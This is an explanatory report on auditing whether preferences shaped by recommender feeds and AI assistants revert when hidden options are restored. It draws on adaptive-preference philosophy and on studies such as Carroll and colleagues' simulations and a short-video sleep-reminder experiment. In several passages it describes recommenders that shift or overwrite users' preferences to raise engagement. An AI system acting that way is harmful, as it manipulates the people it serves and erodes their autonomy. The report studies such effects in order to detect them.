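# Option-Restoration Audits: Testing Whether Preferences Shaped by AI Revert When Lost Options Return

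## What an option-restoration audit is

An option-restoration audit is a test that returns options an AI system had hidden or made hard to reach, then measures whether users' earlier preferences come back. It applies to recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or articles in a feed, and to assistants such as chatbots, which suggest courses of action and increasingly carry them out. Both leave out far more than they show, and people may come to want what remains. Restoring the missing options can show how much a new preference depended on their absence.

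Suppose a woman reads the news through an app, and for years she opens stories about foreign elections and wars as readily as stories about her own parliament. Then the app stops showing her foreign reporting without telling her, and she doesn't go looking for it. A year later, she describes foreign news as boring, and when a friend offers her a foreign story and a domestic one, she picks the domestic one. The app then restores the foreign reporting. Her old interest may return within weeks, which would suggest that her new preference depended on the foreign stories being missing. It may also not return, because she learned something over the year, fell into a routine, or would have changed anyway.

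The foreign reporting is a foreclosed option, meaning content or a choice that the system removed, buried, or stopped offering to a user. A buried story counts because she never sees it, even though she could find it by searching.

### How recommenders and assistants narrow the options

A recommender uses a record of what a user has opened, liked or shared to predict how likely she is to respond to each new item, and puts the likeliest near the top. The code that X, formerly Twitter, published for its "For You" feed in January 2026 works this way. According to xAI, the company behind the code, the system gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from the wider platform. A single model then predicts several kinds of engagement from the user's history, and each post's score is a weighted combination of those predictions. The trade publication PPC Land reported that few hand-written rules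 remain, so the ranking depends mostly on past behaviour.

Foreign reporting can vanish from a feed of this kind without anyone deciding to remove it. The news reader skips a few foreign stories in a busy week, and the predicted likelihood that she will open the next one falls. The feed then shows her fewer, so she has fewer chances to open one, and her record starts to look like that of someone who never cared for them.

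*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes the loop formally. At each step, the recommender shows the user a list of items, called a slate, and the user picks one. The recommender computes the next slate from all previous slates and picks, while the slates may be changing the user's preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) stresses that preferences cause behaviour and behaviour can also create preferences. It defines a preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking for something. A recommender that infers preferences from behaviour is therefore using evidence it helped to produce.

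The recommender is usually graded on the same evidence. Carroll and colleagues point out that standard engagement metrics neither reward nor penalize preference change, so a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well if she stayed engaged. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) identify a related gap in the usual justification for recommenders, which is that they satisfy preferences. They argue that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare relate.

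Stuart Russell, a co-author of the Carroll paper, had earlier argued more boldly in *Human Compatible* that a click-maximizing algorithm does best by changing users so that they become more predictable. zdgroff (2021) quoted the passage in a forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, and asked what supported it. The simulations by Carroll and colleagues give a partial answer. They compared a recommender that sought engagement one step at a time with one that planned for long-run engagement. The planning recommender scored higher on engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers valued the same picks by users' original preferences, it scored −0.08, close to zero, and the short-sighted one scored 1.99. The researchers chose to simulate users who were easier to keep engaged when they held some preferences than others, so that the incentive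 to change preferences would be visible. The result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it does on real platforms.

Assistants narrow options differently from feeds, often by offering one thing instead of a list. In prompts from *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), an AI agent had to choose one item from a list for a person and reply with only its title. The study found that using such agents makes people's choices less distinctive and less diverse. A suggestion can also change what people prefer, as well as what they know. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (2022) models this effect in people who treat a recommendation as a default action.

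Memory adds another filter, because many assistants store notes about a user and a model can take in only a limited amount of text for each request. *Agent Memory as Recommendation* (2026) therefore treats selecting stored notes as a recommendation problem. Sample prompts in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) supply the twenty memories most similar to the request, and the most aggressive version tells the model to omit a memory only if it is completely unrelated and would mislead. If the news reader's assistant has stored a note that she likes domestic politics, the note could be included whenever she asks what happened today. The answer would then favor domestic news, and her follow-up questions probably would too.

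### Sour grapes, learning and habit

The idea that people's wants shrink to fit their circumstances is much older than AI. In a fable told by both Aesop and La Fontaine, a fox who cannot reach some grapes declares them sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster used the fable as a model for what he called adaptive preferences, which people form because other options are, or seem, unavailable.

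Elster was criticizing utilitarianism, under which a social choice is good to the extent that it satisfies individual wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when he is kept from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he expects not to get them. A company makes the same utilitarian argument when it cites the news reader's clicks on domestic politics as proof that its feed serves her well.

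Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that adaptive preferences are troubling because they are explained by a belief that some options are unavailable, rather than by the qualities of the options. The fox, for example, rejects the grapes without having tasted them. Colburn adds that the person is necessarily unaware of this explanation. This separates adaptation from deliberate character planning, in which someone consciously changes her aims to suit her limited options.

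Unlike the fox, who knows that the grapes exist, the news reader may never notice that foreign reporting has gone, and she may conclude that little is happening abroad. The simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' work behave rather like her. They predict what future slates will contain and drift toward preferences that those slates would satisfy, while giving some weight to their existing preferences.

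Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* gives a psychological reason to expect an adaptive preference to give way when the option returns. People who cannot have something work up a dislike of it and dwell on its defects, while the desire survives underneath. If the lover or the promotion becomes available, they easily drop the dislike and admit that they wanted it all along. Elster included reversibility among his proposed criteria for telling adaptive preferences from other kinds. Breakey also describes people who sensibly stop wanting what they cannot get, without any false belief about its worth, and this process does not guarantee that the desire will return quickly when the option does.

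Learning is preference change that comes from experiencing the options themselves or getting information about them. Perhaps the news reader spent her year following a housing bill, came to understand how a committee can gut a law, and found that she cared. Her taste for domestic politics would then come from what she learned about it. An assistant can also produce learning, and sometimes ought to. In *Beyond expert users*, Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026) argue that people often lack the knowledge to have complete preferences about a task, so an agent should help them construct preferences instead of just asking what they want. This kind of influence is not a defect, and an audit that treated every induced change as damage would misclassify it.

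Habit is preference change produced by repetition, and it can persist without any new information. The news reader opens the app over coffee and taps the top domestic story out of routine. From outside, she looks just like the woman who learned. Mongin (1991), reviewing Elster's work, notes that habit and learning look alike outwardly and that both can be irreversible. Mongin's example is a farmer who once worked in the city and returns nostalgically to the countryside. The farmer's return doesn't show whether he is an addict or an informed individual.

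### The five steps

Option-restoration audits have no standard protocol. This report reconstructs a procedure from the philosophy of adaptive preferences, experimental design and research on preference change. Existing experiments contain parts of it. For example, researchers have switched X's feed algorithm on and off for real users. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports a preregistered study of 200 US adults in which talking with a chatbot shifted people's priorities toward personal concerns, but the shift had receded by the next task. The study tracked how the shift faded, which is one part of an audit, but it had no restoration step.

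1. Establish a shift. The auditor asks whether the preference changed and how much of the change the system caused. The induced preference shift is the part that would not have happened without the system. The natural preference shift is how the preference would have changed without the system's steering. Nobody can observe it, since the news reader cannot live the same year twice, so it has to come from an approximation. Carroll and colleagues imagine a user with access to all content and the capacity to process it, then fall back on a user whose recommender picks at random. Readers with similar histories whose feeds kept their foreign reporting would be another stand-in. The choice is partly a judgement: *Constructive Alignment* (2026) observes that cultural and developmental context affects which baseline is appropriate.

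2. Identify the foreclosed options. Here the question is what the system took away, and from whom. Foreign stories might be missing because the ranking buried them, because the publisher closed its foreign desk, or because the reader muted the topic to sleep better. Only the ranking's effect is foreclosure by the system. Muting is closer to Ulysses asking his crew to tie him to the mast, which Mongin, following Elster, calls precommitment and keeps separate from preference change. An auditor who reversed it would be overriding her decision.

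3. Restore them. The auditor asks whether the reader can now find and notice what she had lost. Switching off the rule that hid foreign stories may not be enough, because of carried-over state: whatever outlasts the exposure outside the user's mind, such as followed accounts, a recommender's profile of the user, or an assistant's memory. After a year of domestic clicks, the profile may go on ranking foreign stories near the bottom. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, documented carried-over state on a short-video platform. A campaign of reminders to go to sleep revealed high demand for the promoted content, the recommender updated on that response, and the mix of videos across the system shifted durably.

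4. Measure reversion. How far has the preference moved back, and by when? Reversion is movement toward where the preference would have been without the system, which need not be where it started. The reversion ratio is the share of the induced shift that has disappeared by a stated time after restoration. Some invented figures show the arithmetic. Offered a hundred pairs of stories, the news reader once chose the foreign one 50 times, and after her year without them she chooses it 20 times. Comparable readers with intact feeds drifted from 50 to 45, so the induced shift is 25. Three months after restoration she is at 40 and the comparison readers are still at 45. A gap of 5 remains, 20 of the 25 points have gone, and the ratio is 0.8.

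5. Interpret the result. The auditor asks why the preference returned or stayed. A high ratio fits an adaptive preference that depended on the option's absence. A low one could come from learning, from habit, or from a restoration that carried-over state had quietly undone, and telling these apart takes evidence from the earlier steps. Whether the old preference deserves to return is a further question, and no ratio answers it.

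### The difference from an exposure audit

Most audits of feeds examine what content a system shows. An exposure audit of the news reader's app would find that foreign stories fell from, say, three in ten to none and later returned to three in ten. It would register a full recovery on the day the stories returned, although her preference might not have changed at all.

Her clicks in the feed are a poor measure of her preference because they also depend on which stories it shows. While the feed hides foreign stories, she can't click on them there, however much she would like to. Once they return, she will click on some just because they are there. The invented figures above therefore come from pairs of stories that always include one of each kind.

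*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) treats stated preference, logged recommendations and clicks separately and shows how much they differ in practice. The study covers six months of logs from a mobile news app, with 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended items and 17,512 clicks. On days with a logged recommendation list, 11.29% of clicks were on articles from the user's list, against 9.13% for a comparison drawn from the articles available that day. Many clicks came through other parts of the app, such as headline modules and category tabs. The lists show which stories were available, but the logs cannot confirm that a listed story ever reached the user's screen.

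Those findings complicate the second and third steps of an option-restoration audit. Readers may still find a story that the recommendations leave out, and they may not notice one that has been restored. Park's study was observational and did not change what users saw. The app also kept only each user's current profile, without a full history of edits, so an auditor could not use its records to find out what a reader had said she wanted before her feed changed.

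## What reversion can and cannot show

Suppose an auditor has overcome those difficulties. The foreign stories are back, the news reader has noticed them, and within a few months she chooses them about as often as she once did. Concluding from this that her taste for domestic politics was sour grapes requires two premises: preferences that arise because options are missing tend to reverse when the options return, and preferences with other causes tend not to. Elster defended something like both, but with exceptions that limit what an audit can show.

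### Elster's classification

In *Sour Grapes – Utilitarianism and the Genesis of Wants* (1982), Elster sorts preference changes partly by direction. Adaptive change moves wants toward what is possible, and counteradaptive change moves them away from it, as when someone prefers London while living in Paris and Paris while living in London. A feed could produce both kinds of change. If the news reader hears that her app has been hiding foreign stories, she may crave them because they are forbidden, and lose interest once she has them.

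Elster also distinguishes adaptation, which is caused by something like a drive to reduce frustration, from character planning, which is deliberate and which he associates with Stoic and Buddhist thought. In his account, adaptation tends to overshoot and usually lowers a person's opinion of the options she can't have, whereas planning aims to raise her opinion of the ones she can.

An audit relies on the part of the classification that concerns reversibility. Elster imagines a farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to prefer it. Sending him back to the countryside could restore his old preference if he had only got used to the city and resigned himself to it, but would not by itself do so if he had learned what city life offers. Elster treats irreversibility as the main feature that separates learning from adaptation in such cases. But he grants that addiction can also be irreversible,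 and that a learned preference can reverse, sometimes without further learning.

An option-restoration audit does the equivalent of sending the labourer home, and both exceptions apply to it. Elster's distinction between adaptive preferences and wishful thinking also applies. Wishful thinking distorts how a person perceives her situation, not how she values it. In the French version of the fable, for example, the fox thinks the grapes are green. A news reader who has concluded that little is happening abroad has made a similar mistake, and a week of restored headlines would correct it. Her interest would then return because she had learned something, but her choices would look the same as if an adaptive preference had reverted.

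### The no-reversal condition

Elster tentatively proposed a formal condition for autonomous preferences, which are roughly preferences that are a person's own. Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets, each containing the options a person can choose from at some time. The condition is that there should be no x and y such that she strictly prefers x to y under S₁ and y to x under S₂. Here x and y can be any possibilities, including ones she can't currently have. This version is from the 1982 essay, and Mongin's description of page 131 of the book agrees with it (*Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy*, 1991).

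The condition allows a strict preference to become indifference, or indifference to become a preference. It rules out only a complete reversal. For example, when the fox gives up on the grapes, he should not also switch from preferring raspberries to preferring strawberries. Elster also describes a free civilian who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, but who, once inside, prefers being a guard even to being free. If he had instead become indifferent between freedom and imprisonment, while still ranking both above being a guard, Elster would have considered this truly Stoic self-mastery.

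For the news reader, S₁ is the feed with foreign reporting and S₂ is the feed without it. Measuring her preference before and after the stories disappear could reveal a reversal, but learning or habit can also cause one. Restoring S₁ allows a third measurement, which shows whether her ranking changes with the feasible set or changed once and stayed that way.

| Cause of the change | Before | While foreign stories are missing | After restoration |
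|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Prefers foreign | Prefers domestic | Prefers foreign |
| Learning | Prefers foreign | Prefers domestic | Prefers domestic |
| Habit | Prefers foreign | Prefers domestic | Prefers domestic |

Real cases can depart from all of these textbook patterns. The condition is also coarser than the reversion ratio. In the invented figures used earlier, the reader first chose the foreign story in 50 of 100 pairs, then in 20, and in 40 after restoration. She started out indifferent, so her choices never violated Elster's condition. Yet comparable readers with intact feeds had drifted to 45, so the gap between her and them shrank from 25 points to 5, a reversion ratio of 0.8. If she had started at 70, the fall to 20 would have violated the condition.

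The condition can also reveal changes that a comparison of foreign with domestic stories misses. Suppose the reader used to prefer foreign elections to foreign wars but comes to prefer wars while both are missing. Elster regards such a switch as plainly irrational, because adjusting to a new set of options gives the reader no reason to reorder the old ones. An auditor could test for it by including some pairs of foreign stories. Events abroad could also change that ranking, so the auditor would still need to compare these readers with others whose feeds are intact.

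Elster came close to proposing an audit when he suggested that one might detect people with adaptive preferences by checking whether their preferences vary systematically with the options available to them. But he expected only a crude correlation, since a person's tendency to adapt may vary over time.

### Mongin's objections

Mongin objects that Elster conflates two kinds of dependence. The fox's preference depends on what he can reach. The person torn between Paris and London can leave either city at any time, so the options stay the same and only the person's present state changes. Elster thought the difference was merely conceptual, because living in a city can be described as having a certain range of lives to choose from.

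This difference matters in an audit because restoration changes what the news reader can choose, but not what she has been reading. If her preference depends on the available options, she may recover her interest as soon as she knows the foreign stories are back. If it depends on what she currently reads, her interest may not return until she reads foreign stories again, which she may not do because she now prefers domestic ones. A low reversion ratio could then mean only that nobody prompted her to try the restored option.

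Elster's condition also requires people to rank options they can't have. Mongin accepts that a shopper can judge goods she can't afford, but doubts that the method works in general. In Elster's account of the Industrial Revolution, people living before it have to evaluate an industrial society they have never seen. The news reader has an easier task, since she remembers foreign reporting. She would have more trouble with a kind of coverage that began during the year foreign reporting was missing.

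Elster's central example, the Industrial Revolution, raises a deeper problem. He compares a preindustrial society, x, with the industrial society that replaced it, y, and with a possible society, z, that spreads the benefits of industry further. People with preindustrial preferences rank x first, while people with industrial preferences rank z above y and y above x. This reversal of x and y breaks the no-reversal condition, yet Elster counts the change as a gain in autonomy because people have begun to want something beyond their reach. Mongin concludes that Elster's two signs of autonomy, wanting more than one can have and never reversing a strict preference, conflict in this example.

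In a partial answer, Elster relies on the first sign to diagnose the release from adaptation and doubts that the second will apply widely, because conscious character planning is rare. This preserves the example but weakens the condition, because if a reversal can accompany liberation as well as resignation, finding one does not show which has happened. The condition also treats S₁ and S₂ alike, so it does not favour the earlier ranking over the later one.

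Brian Barry objected in the London Review of Books that hardly anyone was alive in both 1750 and 1850, so it is unclear whose preferences Elster is comparing. An audit avoids that problem by following the same people throughout, but it doesn't avoid Mongin's. Someone who goes back to reading foreign news may have escaped adaptation, or she may have adapted to the restored feed. Elster calls the second possibility readaptation. In that case, her old preference was as much a product of the feed as the new one.

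To tell them apart, Elster would ask whether the best thing she can imagine is now outside the feed. She might start asking for reports from countries that the app has never covered. She might also become less satisfied. Elster cites a finding from *The American Soldier*, a study of US servicemen, that soldiers were more frustrated over promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. One explanation he considers is that better prospects released soldiers from sour grapes, so they began to want promotion and to mind not getting it. An auditor who relied on satisfaction ratings could mistake such a release for harm.

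Mongin is also uneasy about the distinction between habit and learning. In his summary of Elster's 1983 book, both are irreversible, and either could explain his farmer's return from the city. Separating them leads Elster to the idea of a divided self, which Mongin finds relevant but sketchy, and hard to reconcile with a theory of rationality as mere consistency. Elster's 1982 essay instead groups "habituation and resignation" together as adaptive change, which can reverse. Whether habits persist after options are restored is therefore an empirical question, and an auditor's assumption about it can change the verdict.

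### Von Weizsäcker's adaptive preferences

Economists also use the term "adaptive preferences" in a sense that leads to different expectations about restoration. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, von Weizsäcker (2005) acknowledges that his meaning is closely related to Elster's, but it does not require any option to be unavailable. People with adaptive preferences in his sense come to favour whatever they have adapted to, partly because it is more familiar.

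*Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2013) gives the formal definition. Let x and y be baskets of goods, and let ρ(x) be the preferences a person eventually forms if she keeps consuming x. Her preferences are adaptive if, whenever she prefers y to x under ρ(x), she also prefers y to x under ρ(y). The same must hold for liking y at least as much as x. For instance, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris must still prefer Paris after settling there. Von Weizsäcker also calls this preference conservatism, a name that avoids confusion with sour grapes.

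The definition allows a person to prefer Paris when she is used to Paris and Berlin when she is used to Berlin. If each city counts as a feasible set, as Elster's shorthand permits, that pattern violates the no-reversal condition. Elster treats the pattern as a sign of lost autonomy, while von Weizsäcker treats it as an ordinary consequence of getting used to things.

Von Weizsäcker wanted to rescue the idea of economic progress when preferences change along with the economy. He defines an improvement sequence as a series of baskets in which the person prefers each one to the last, judged by the preferences that the last one gave her. His main theorem is that, if preferences are adaptive, such a sequence never leads back to its starting point. The theorem also needs these assumptions:

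- Continuity: a sufficiently small change in the baskets or in the preferences does not overturn a strict preference.
- Non-satiation: a person prefers a basket with more of everything she already consumes.
- Regularity: with two goods, the indifference curves that two different preferences draw through the same basket either coincide or meet only there. With more goods, it must also be possible to replace an indirect route between two baskets with a more direct one.

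He proves this for a simplified model in which preferences catch up with consumption after one period. For continuous time, he also assumes that adjusting to constant consumption never makes a person worse off. Conversely, if improvement sequences never circle back and long-run demand does not depend on a person's initial preferences, then her preferences must be adaptive, assuming continuity and non-satiation.

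A small example shows why the extra assumptions matter. When a person is used to A, she ranks B first, then A, then C. When she is used to B, she ranks C first, then B, then A. When she is used to C, she ranks A first, then C, then B. Her preferences are adaptive, yet she can go from A to B to C and back to A, and welcome every step. Preferences over three indivisible options, such as three versions of a news feed, can form this kind of cycle. The theorem is better suited to quantities that vary smoothly, such as the hours she spends on each kind of story.

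The definition alone does not determine whether a person will go back to an option when it returns. But if the news reader, who is used to domestic stories, prefers the foreign ones when they are restored, the definition implies that she will still prefer them once she is used to them again. If she then went back to preferring domestic stories, that would contradict the theory. If she stayed with domestic stories from the start, that would be consistent with the theory but would count against sour grapes in Elster's sense.

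Von Weizsäcker's example with two goods gives a more definite prediction. A person consumes the goods in the ratio z = b·w^μ·p^(−1/γ), where p is their relative price and w is a weighted average of past ratios. The exponent μ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly past consumption affects current consumption, b is a constant weight, and 1/γ measures how readily she substitutes one good for the other. The average w moves toward the current ratio at a rate α, so dw/dt = α(z − w). With a constant price, z approaches the same value wherever it started, so restoration leads to complete reversion, given enough time.

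An example with invented numbers shows how long that could take. Let z be the ratio of foreign to domestic reading, set μ at one half, and choose units so that z settles at 1 in the long run. Suppose a year without foreign stories cuts w from 1 to 0.16. When the stories return, z starts at the square root of 0.16, or 0.4, which leaves a gap of 0.6. The equation gives a gap of 0.24 after one year and about 0.10 after two, so the reversion ratios are 0.6 and 0.84. An auditor who stopped after three months would record a reversion ratio of only about 0.2.

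Complete reversion depends on demand having a single resting point. Von Weizsäcker also considers cases in which the resting point depends on a person's initial preferences. He thinks that in these cases the person is very likely to end up with a basket that is better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. A reader in that position could stay with domestic news permanently because of the missing year.

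### How far a result should change the auditor's mind

An auditor can allow for these uncertainties by treating the result as evidence that makes some explanations likelier, using Bayes' rule. Suppose that before restoration the auditor gives adaptation a probability of 0.4, learning 0.3 and habit 0.3. Suppose also that an adaptive preference has a 0.7 chance of reverting by the end of the audit, and a learned or habitual one a 0.2 chance. All these numbers are made up. For 1,000 users, they give the following counts:

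| Cause of the shift | Users | Revert | Do not revert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adaptation | 400 | 280 | 120 |
| Learning | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Habit | 300 | 60 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |

Of the 400 users who revert, 280 had adapted, so seeing a user revert raises the probability of adaptation from 0.40 to 0.70 and lowers the probabilities of learning and habit to 0.15 each. Of the 600 who do not revert, 120 had adapted, so the probability of adaptation falls to 0.20, while learning and habit rise to 0.40 each.

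As long as preferences formed by learning and by habit are equally likely to revert, the audit's result cannot change the odds between the two explanations, however many users the auditor studies. Treating every reversion as proof of adaptation would misclassify 120 of the 400 users who revert and miss 120 of the 400 who had adapted.

The answer depends on how often habits are assumed to revert. Elster's 1982 essay treats habituation as reversible, so suppose that habits revert as often as adaptive preferences do, with a probability of 0.7. Reversion then raises the probability of adaptation only to 0.51, with habit at 0.38. Non-reversion becomes more informative, raising the probability of learning to 0.53. The audit would then provide little evidence about whether a shift was adaptation or habit, and more about whether the user had learned something.

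### False positives and false negatives

A false positive occurs when a learned or habitual preference reverts and is mistaken for an adaptive one. Forgetting can cause this. The news reader may lose interest in domestic politics once the housing bill that drew her in has passed and she forgets its details. Readers whose foreign stories stay hidden would also forget, so comparing her with them would help to reveal the error.

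Temptation is harder to detect. During a year without foreign news, a news app user may have found that she sleeps better when she doesn't watch war footage. When the footage returns, she watches it anyway, so her choices revert even though she would still rather not watch it. Asking her which stories she wants the app to show, as well as recording which ones she picks, could reveal the conflict.

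Novelty might produce an early burst of interest in stories she hasn't seen for a year. Von Weizsäcker gives the related example of a person who may want fish after several days of meat, without any lasting change in taste. He recommends measuring over periods long enough to cover such cycles, and the same advice applies to feeds. Learning can also look like reversion if the restored stories teach her something that makes foreign politics more interesting than it was before. Chance and flawed measurement can produce apparent reversion even when no preference has changed.

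False negatives are adaptive preferences that fail to revert. Elster argues that necessity is not shaping a person's wish to do something if she knows she is free to do it and free not to. A reader who has not noticed the restored stories does not meet that condition. Restoring only a few stories may not be enough either. Drawing on studies of social mobility, Elster suggests that people with a slim chance of getting ahead tend to act as though they had none. A reader who sees one foreign story a week might likewise keep treating foreign news as unavailable.

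An adaptive preference can also turn into a habit. The reader may have lost interest in foreign news because it was missing, then built a morning routine around domestic stories over the year. That routine could sustain her preference after the original cause is gone. Her preference would then be both an adaptation and a habit, and the Bayesian example would be too simple because it gives each user a single cause.

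### Separating learning from habit

The audit needs other evidence to distinguish learning from habit. An auditor could ask the reader why she prefers domestic news. A habitual reader might say that she always starts there, while someone who has learned might explain how committees change a bill. But even a fluent explanation is weak evidence, because a person who has adapted may also give reasons that sound like learning. If adaptation is unconscious, as Colburn holds, she would not know to mention the missing stories. Elster makes a similar point about wishful thinking: a person can have good grounds for a belief and still hold it for some other reason.

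Barry suggested that the fox is irrational because he deludes himself, and that most people, without deluding themselves, lose their taste for things they can't get. *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality*, a 1999 reply to Elster, likewise argues that people can adapt to their circumstances and remain autonomous. Barry's suggestion gives an auditor something to check, though it doesn't settle whether such preferences deserve deference. The auditor could ask the reader to estimate how many important foreign events she missed last month. A gross underestimate would suggest that her preference rests partly on mistaken beliefs about the world.

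A knowledge test measures what the user has learned about domestic politics since the foreign stories vanished. In the invented example, suppose a user who learned has a 0.8 chance of passing, and a user in either of the other groups has a 0.3 chance. If a user who did not revert then passes, the probability of learning rises from 0.40 to 0.64, while habit falls to 0.24 and adaptation to 0.12. But someone who reads domestic news every morning out of habit will also learn about domestic politics, so she may pass the test even though that knowledge plays no part in her preference.

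A more revealing test would check whether her choices follow what she knows. The auditor could offer her a foreign story about a committee gutting a law, alongside some domestic gossip. If she learned to care about how laws are made, the foreign story should appeal to her. If she taps domestic stories out of routine, she will probably pick the gossip. The auditor could also change the app's layout so that domestic news no longer comes first, which would disrupt a routine but leave her knowledge intact.

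The auditor could also ask her to sample the restored option, for instance by reading a few foreign stories every day for two weeks, and then measure her preference again. Elster similarly recommended that social policy let people try alternatives without committing to them, so that their preferences rest on experience. Sampling also addresses Mongin's point about present states, because it changes what she reads as well as what she could read. If her old interest then returns, her preference for domestic news probably depended on routine or on lack of contact with foreign news. If it does not, learning becomes a more likely explanation, though a strong habit could survive two weeks. Sampling can also teach her something new, so the auditor should test her knowledge of foreign affairs before and after.

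## Identifying foreclosed options and putting them back

An auditor has to establish that the news reader's feed was leaving out foreign stories before inviting her to sample them again. Every feed leaves out nearly all the content available. On the Chinese short-video platform that Luo and colleagues studied, the recommender narrows billions of videos to several million candidates, scores them for the user, and sends her the 10 to 20 with the highest scores. A typical user receives about 400 videos a day. The absence of any one video therefore means little. The auditor has to look for a whole kind of content that a user could have had, used to choose, and no longer gets.

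### Finding what the system left out

An auditor with access to a platform's logs can compare the items eligible for a feed (the candidate set) with the items that appeared in it. If foreign stories enter the news reader's candidate set but never reach her screen, the ranking removed them, and if they never enter the set, an earlier filter did. The auditor should compare feeds from the same hour and place, because ranking scores can depend on both.

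The auditor can also use logs to separate what users are offered from what they play. Luo and colleagues define a category's conversion rate as the number of its videos a user plays divided by the number she receives. Users in their control group received about 34 selfie videos a day and played 5, but received about 17 civic-news videos and played 8. A high conversion rate combined with a small share of the feed is a reason to suspect foreclosure, but not proof, because the recommender may already be picking out the few news videos that suit each user.

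Outsiders rarely see candidate sets, but they can compare the personalized feed with an unpersonalized one, ideally on the same account at the same moment. If foreign stories appear only in the unpersonalized feed, that suggests personalization removed them from the other. A story's absence from both feeds is weaker evidence about personalization, because the platform may rank the story low for everyone, or the unpersonalized feed may draw only on accounts that the user follows.

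For an assistant, the auditor can ask the same question from several accounts, with memory on and off, repeating it many times because the answers vary. If the news reader's assistant mentions a foreign event in 4 of 40 answers to "What happened today?" with memory on, in 22 of 40 with memory off, and in 23 of 40 on a new account, the notes stored in memory are the likely cause. If the count stayed near 4 in all three conditions, switching off memory would not bring back the foreign news, and the auditor would look at the model itself or the news sources it searches.

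### Four strengths of restoration

An auditor can make the missing option available, show it to the user, make it the default, or do all three and also reset carried-over state. Each stronger intervention restores more of the user's old situation but interferes more with her present one.

Making an option available means only that the reader can get it if she looks. The news app might add a tab that lists every story in order of publication, but she may never notice it, or she may open it once and find the old feed back the next morning. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over a similar problem. Facebook and Instagram offered feeds without profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict what someone is like or wants. Fabbri (2026) recounts in *Ineffective by design* that users had trouble finding these feeds and that the apps returned to the profiled version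 at the start of every session. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had violated the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms. The judges reasoned that making people choose repeatedly leads to choice fatigue. Golunova (2025) reports in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* that the court ordered Meta to keep a user's choice when she reopens the app or moves to another section. An audit that relied on the old setting might have restored the option for only a few minutes at a time.

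Showing the option means placing foreign stories in the feed the reader already uses. She no longer has to search for them, but their placement implies that the app recommends them, and seeing them repeatedly could create an interest she never had. An auditor can check for this by giving other readers the same number of extra stories on a subject they had not lost, such as science. If their interest in science grows as much as the first group's interest in foreign news, extra exposure probably explains both increases.

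If the app makes the full mix of stories the default, the reader sees foreign news every day unless she changes the setting. But people often keep a default out of inertia, so what she reads under it is weak evidence of what she would choose. She may also switch back on the first day and hardly experience the restoration.

A reset removes obstacles that survive the other changes. The app clears its profile of the reader, and the assistant deletes its notes about her. This can erase things she values, such as a note about an allergy, along with the note about domestic politics. A reset also may not last. If she still taps domestic stories on the first morning, the app will use those taps to build her new profile, and the feed may narrow again within days.

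The European Data Protection Board addresses part of this problem in its *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), stating that a platform should not keep profiling a user while she has the unprofiled option switched on. A year of chronological reading would then add nothing to the profile. But the existing profile would remain, so the reader could get her old domestic feed back as soon as she turned personalization on again.

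An auditor learns more by randomly assigning readers to different strengths of restoration than by using a single strength. If foreign reading recovers only among readers whose profiles the app has reset, the old profiles were probably suppressing it. If it recovers equally without a reset, the profiles were probably not the main obstacle.

### The sleep campaign that increased late-night use

Luo and colleagues tested something close to showing an option, on a very large scale. The platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From April 29 to May 6, 2022, it added a fixed bonus to these videos' ranking scores when users in the treatment group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. The bonus ended for each user once a reminder appeared in her feed, so the campaign directly changed at most about one in 400 of a day's recommendations.

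The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to the treatment group and left the rest on the standard ranking. The researchers then sampled 100,000 users from each group, all active on the first day. Only 18.48% of the treatment sample received a reminder, because many people never opened the app at night and the bonus did not guarantee a place in the feed. In the control sample, 2.26% received one through the standard ranking.

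The reminders had the opposite of their intended effect:

| Outcome during the campaign | Treatment group compared with control | Estimated effect on users who got a reminder because of the bonus |
|---|---:|---:|
| Total time on the app | +2.18% | +13.51% |
| Time between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +92.85% |
| Video playing time | +2.71% | +16.77% |
| Live-stream viewing | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

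The estimates on the right are the gap in usage between the groups divided by the 16.22-point gap in the share of users who received a reminder. They assume that the bonus affected people only by delivering a reminder.

Part of the effect outlasted the campaign. In the weekly data, the treatment group's late-night use was 13.82% above the control group's during the campaign, 6.93% above a week later, and 3.60% above in the eighth week. Total time on the app stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks, after which the researchers could no longer detect a difference.

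The mix of videos changed too. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, games had a 3.89% larger share of the treatment group's recommendations than of the control group's, while current-affairs news had a 1.29% smaller share. These changes are relative and small. Games went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%.

Luo and colleagues attribute the persistence to what the recommender learned. In their model, a user has a fixed interest θ in some kind of content, and the recommender relies on an estimate of it, m. If m is too low, the recommender rarely serves that content, so it gets little evidence that m is wrong. New evidence moves m toward θ by ω·|θ − m|, where ω is between 0 and 1 and grows with the quality of the evidence. Changing the feed has a cost, so the platform does it only when this movement exceeds a threshold, Δ.

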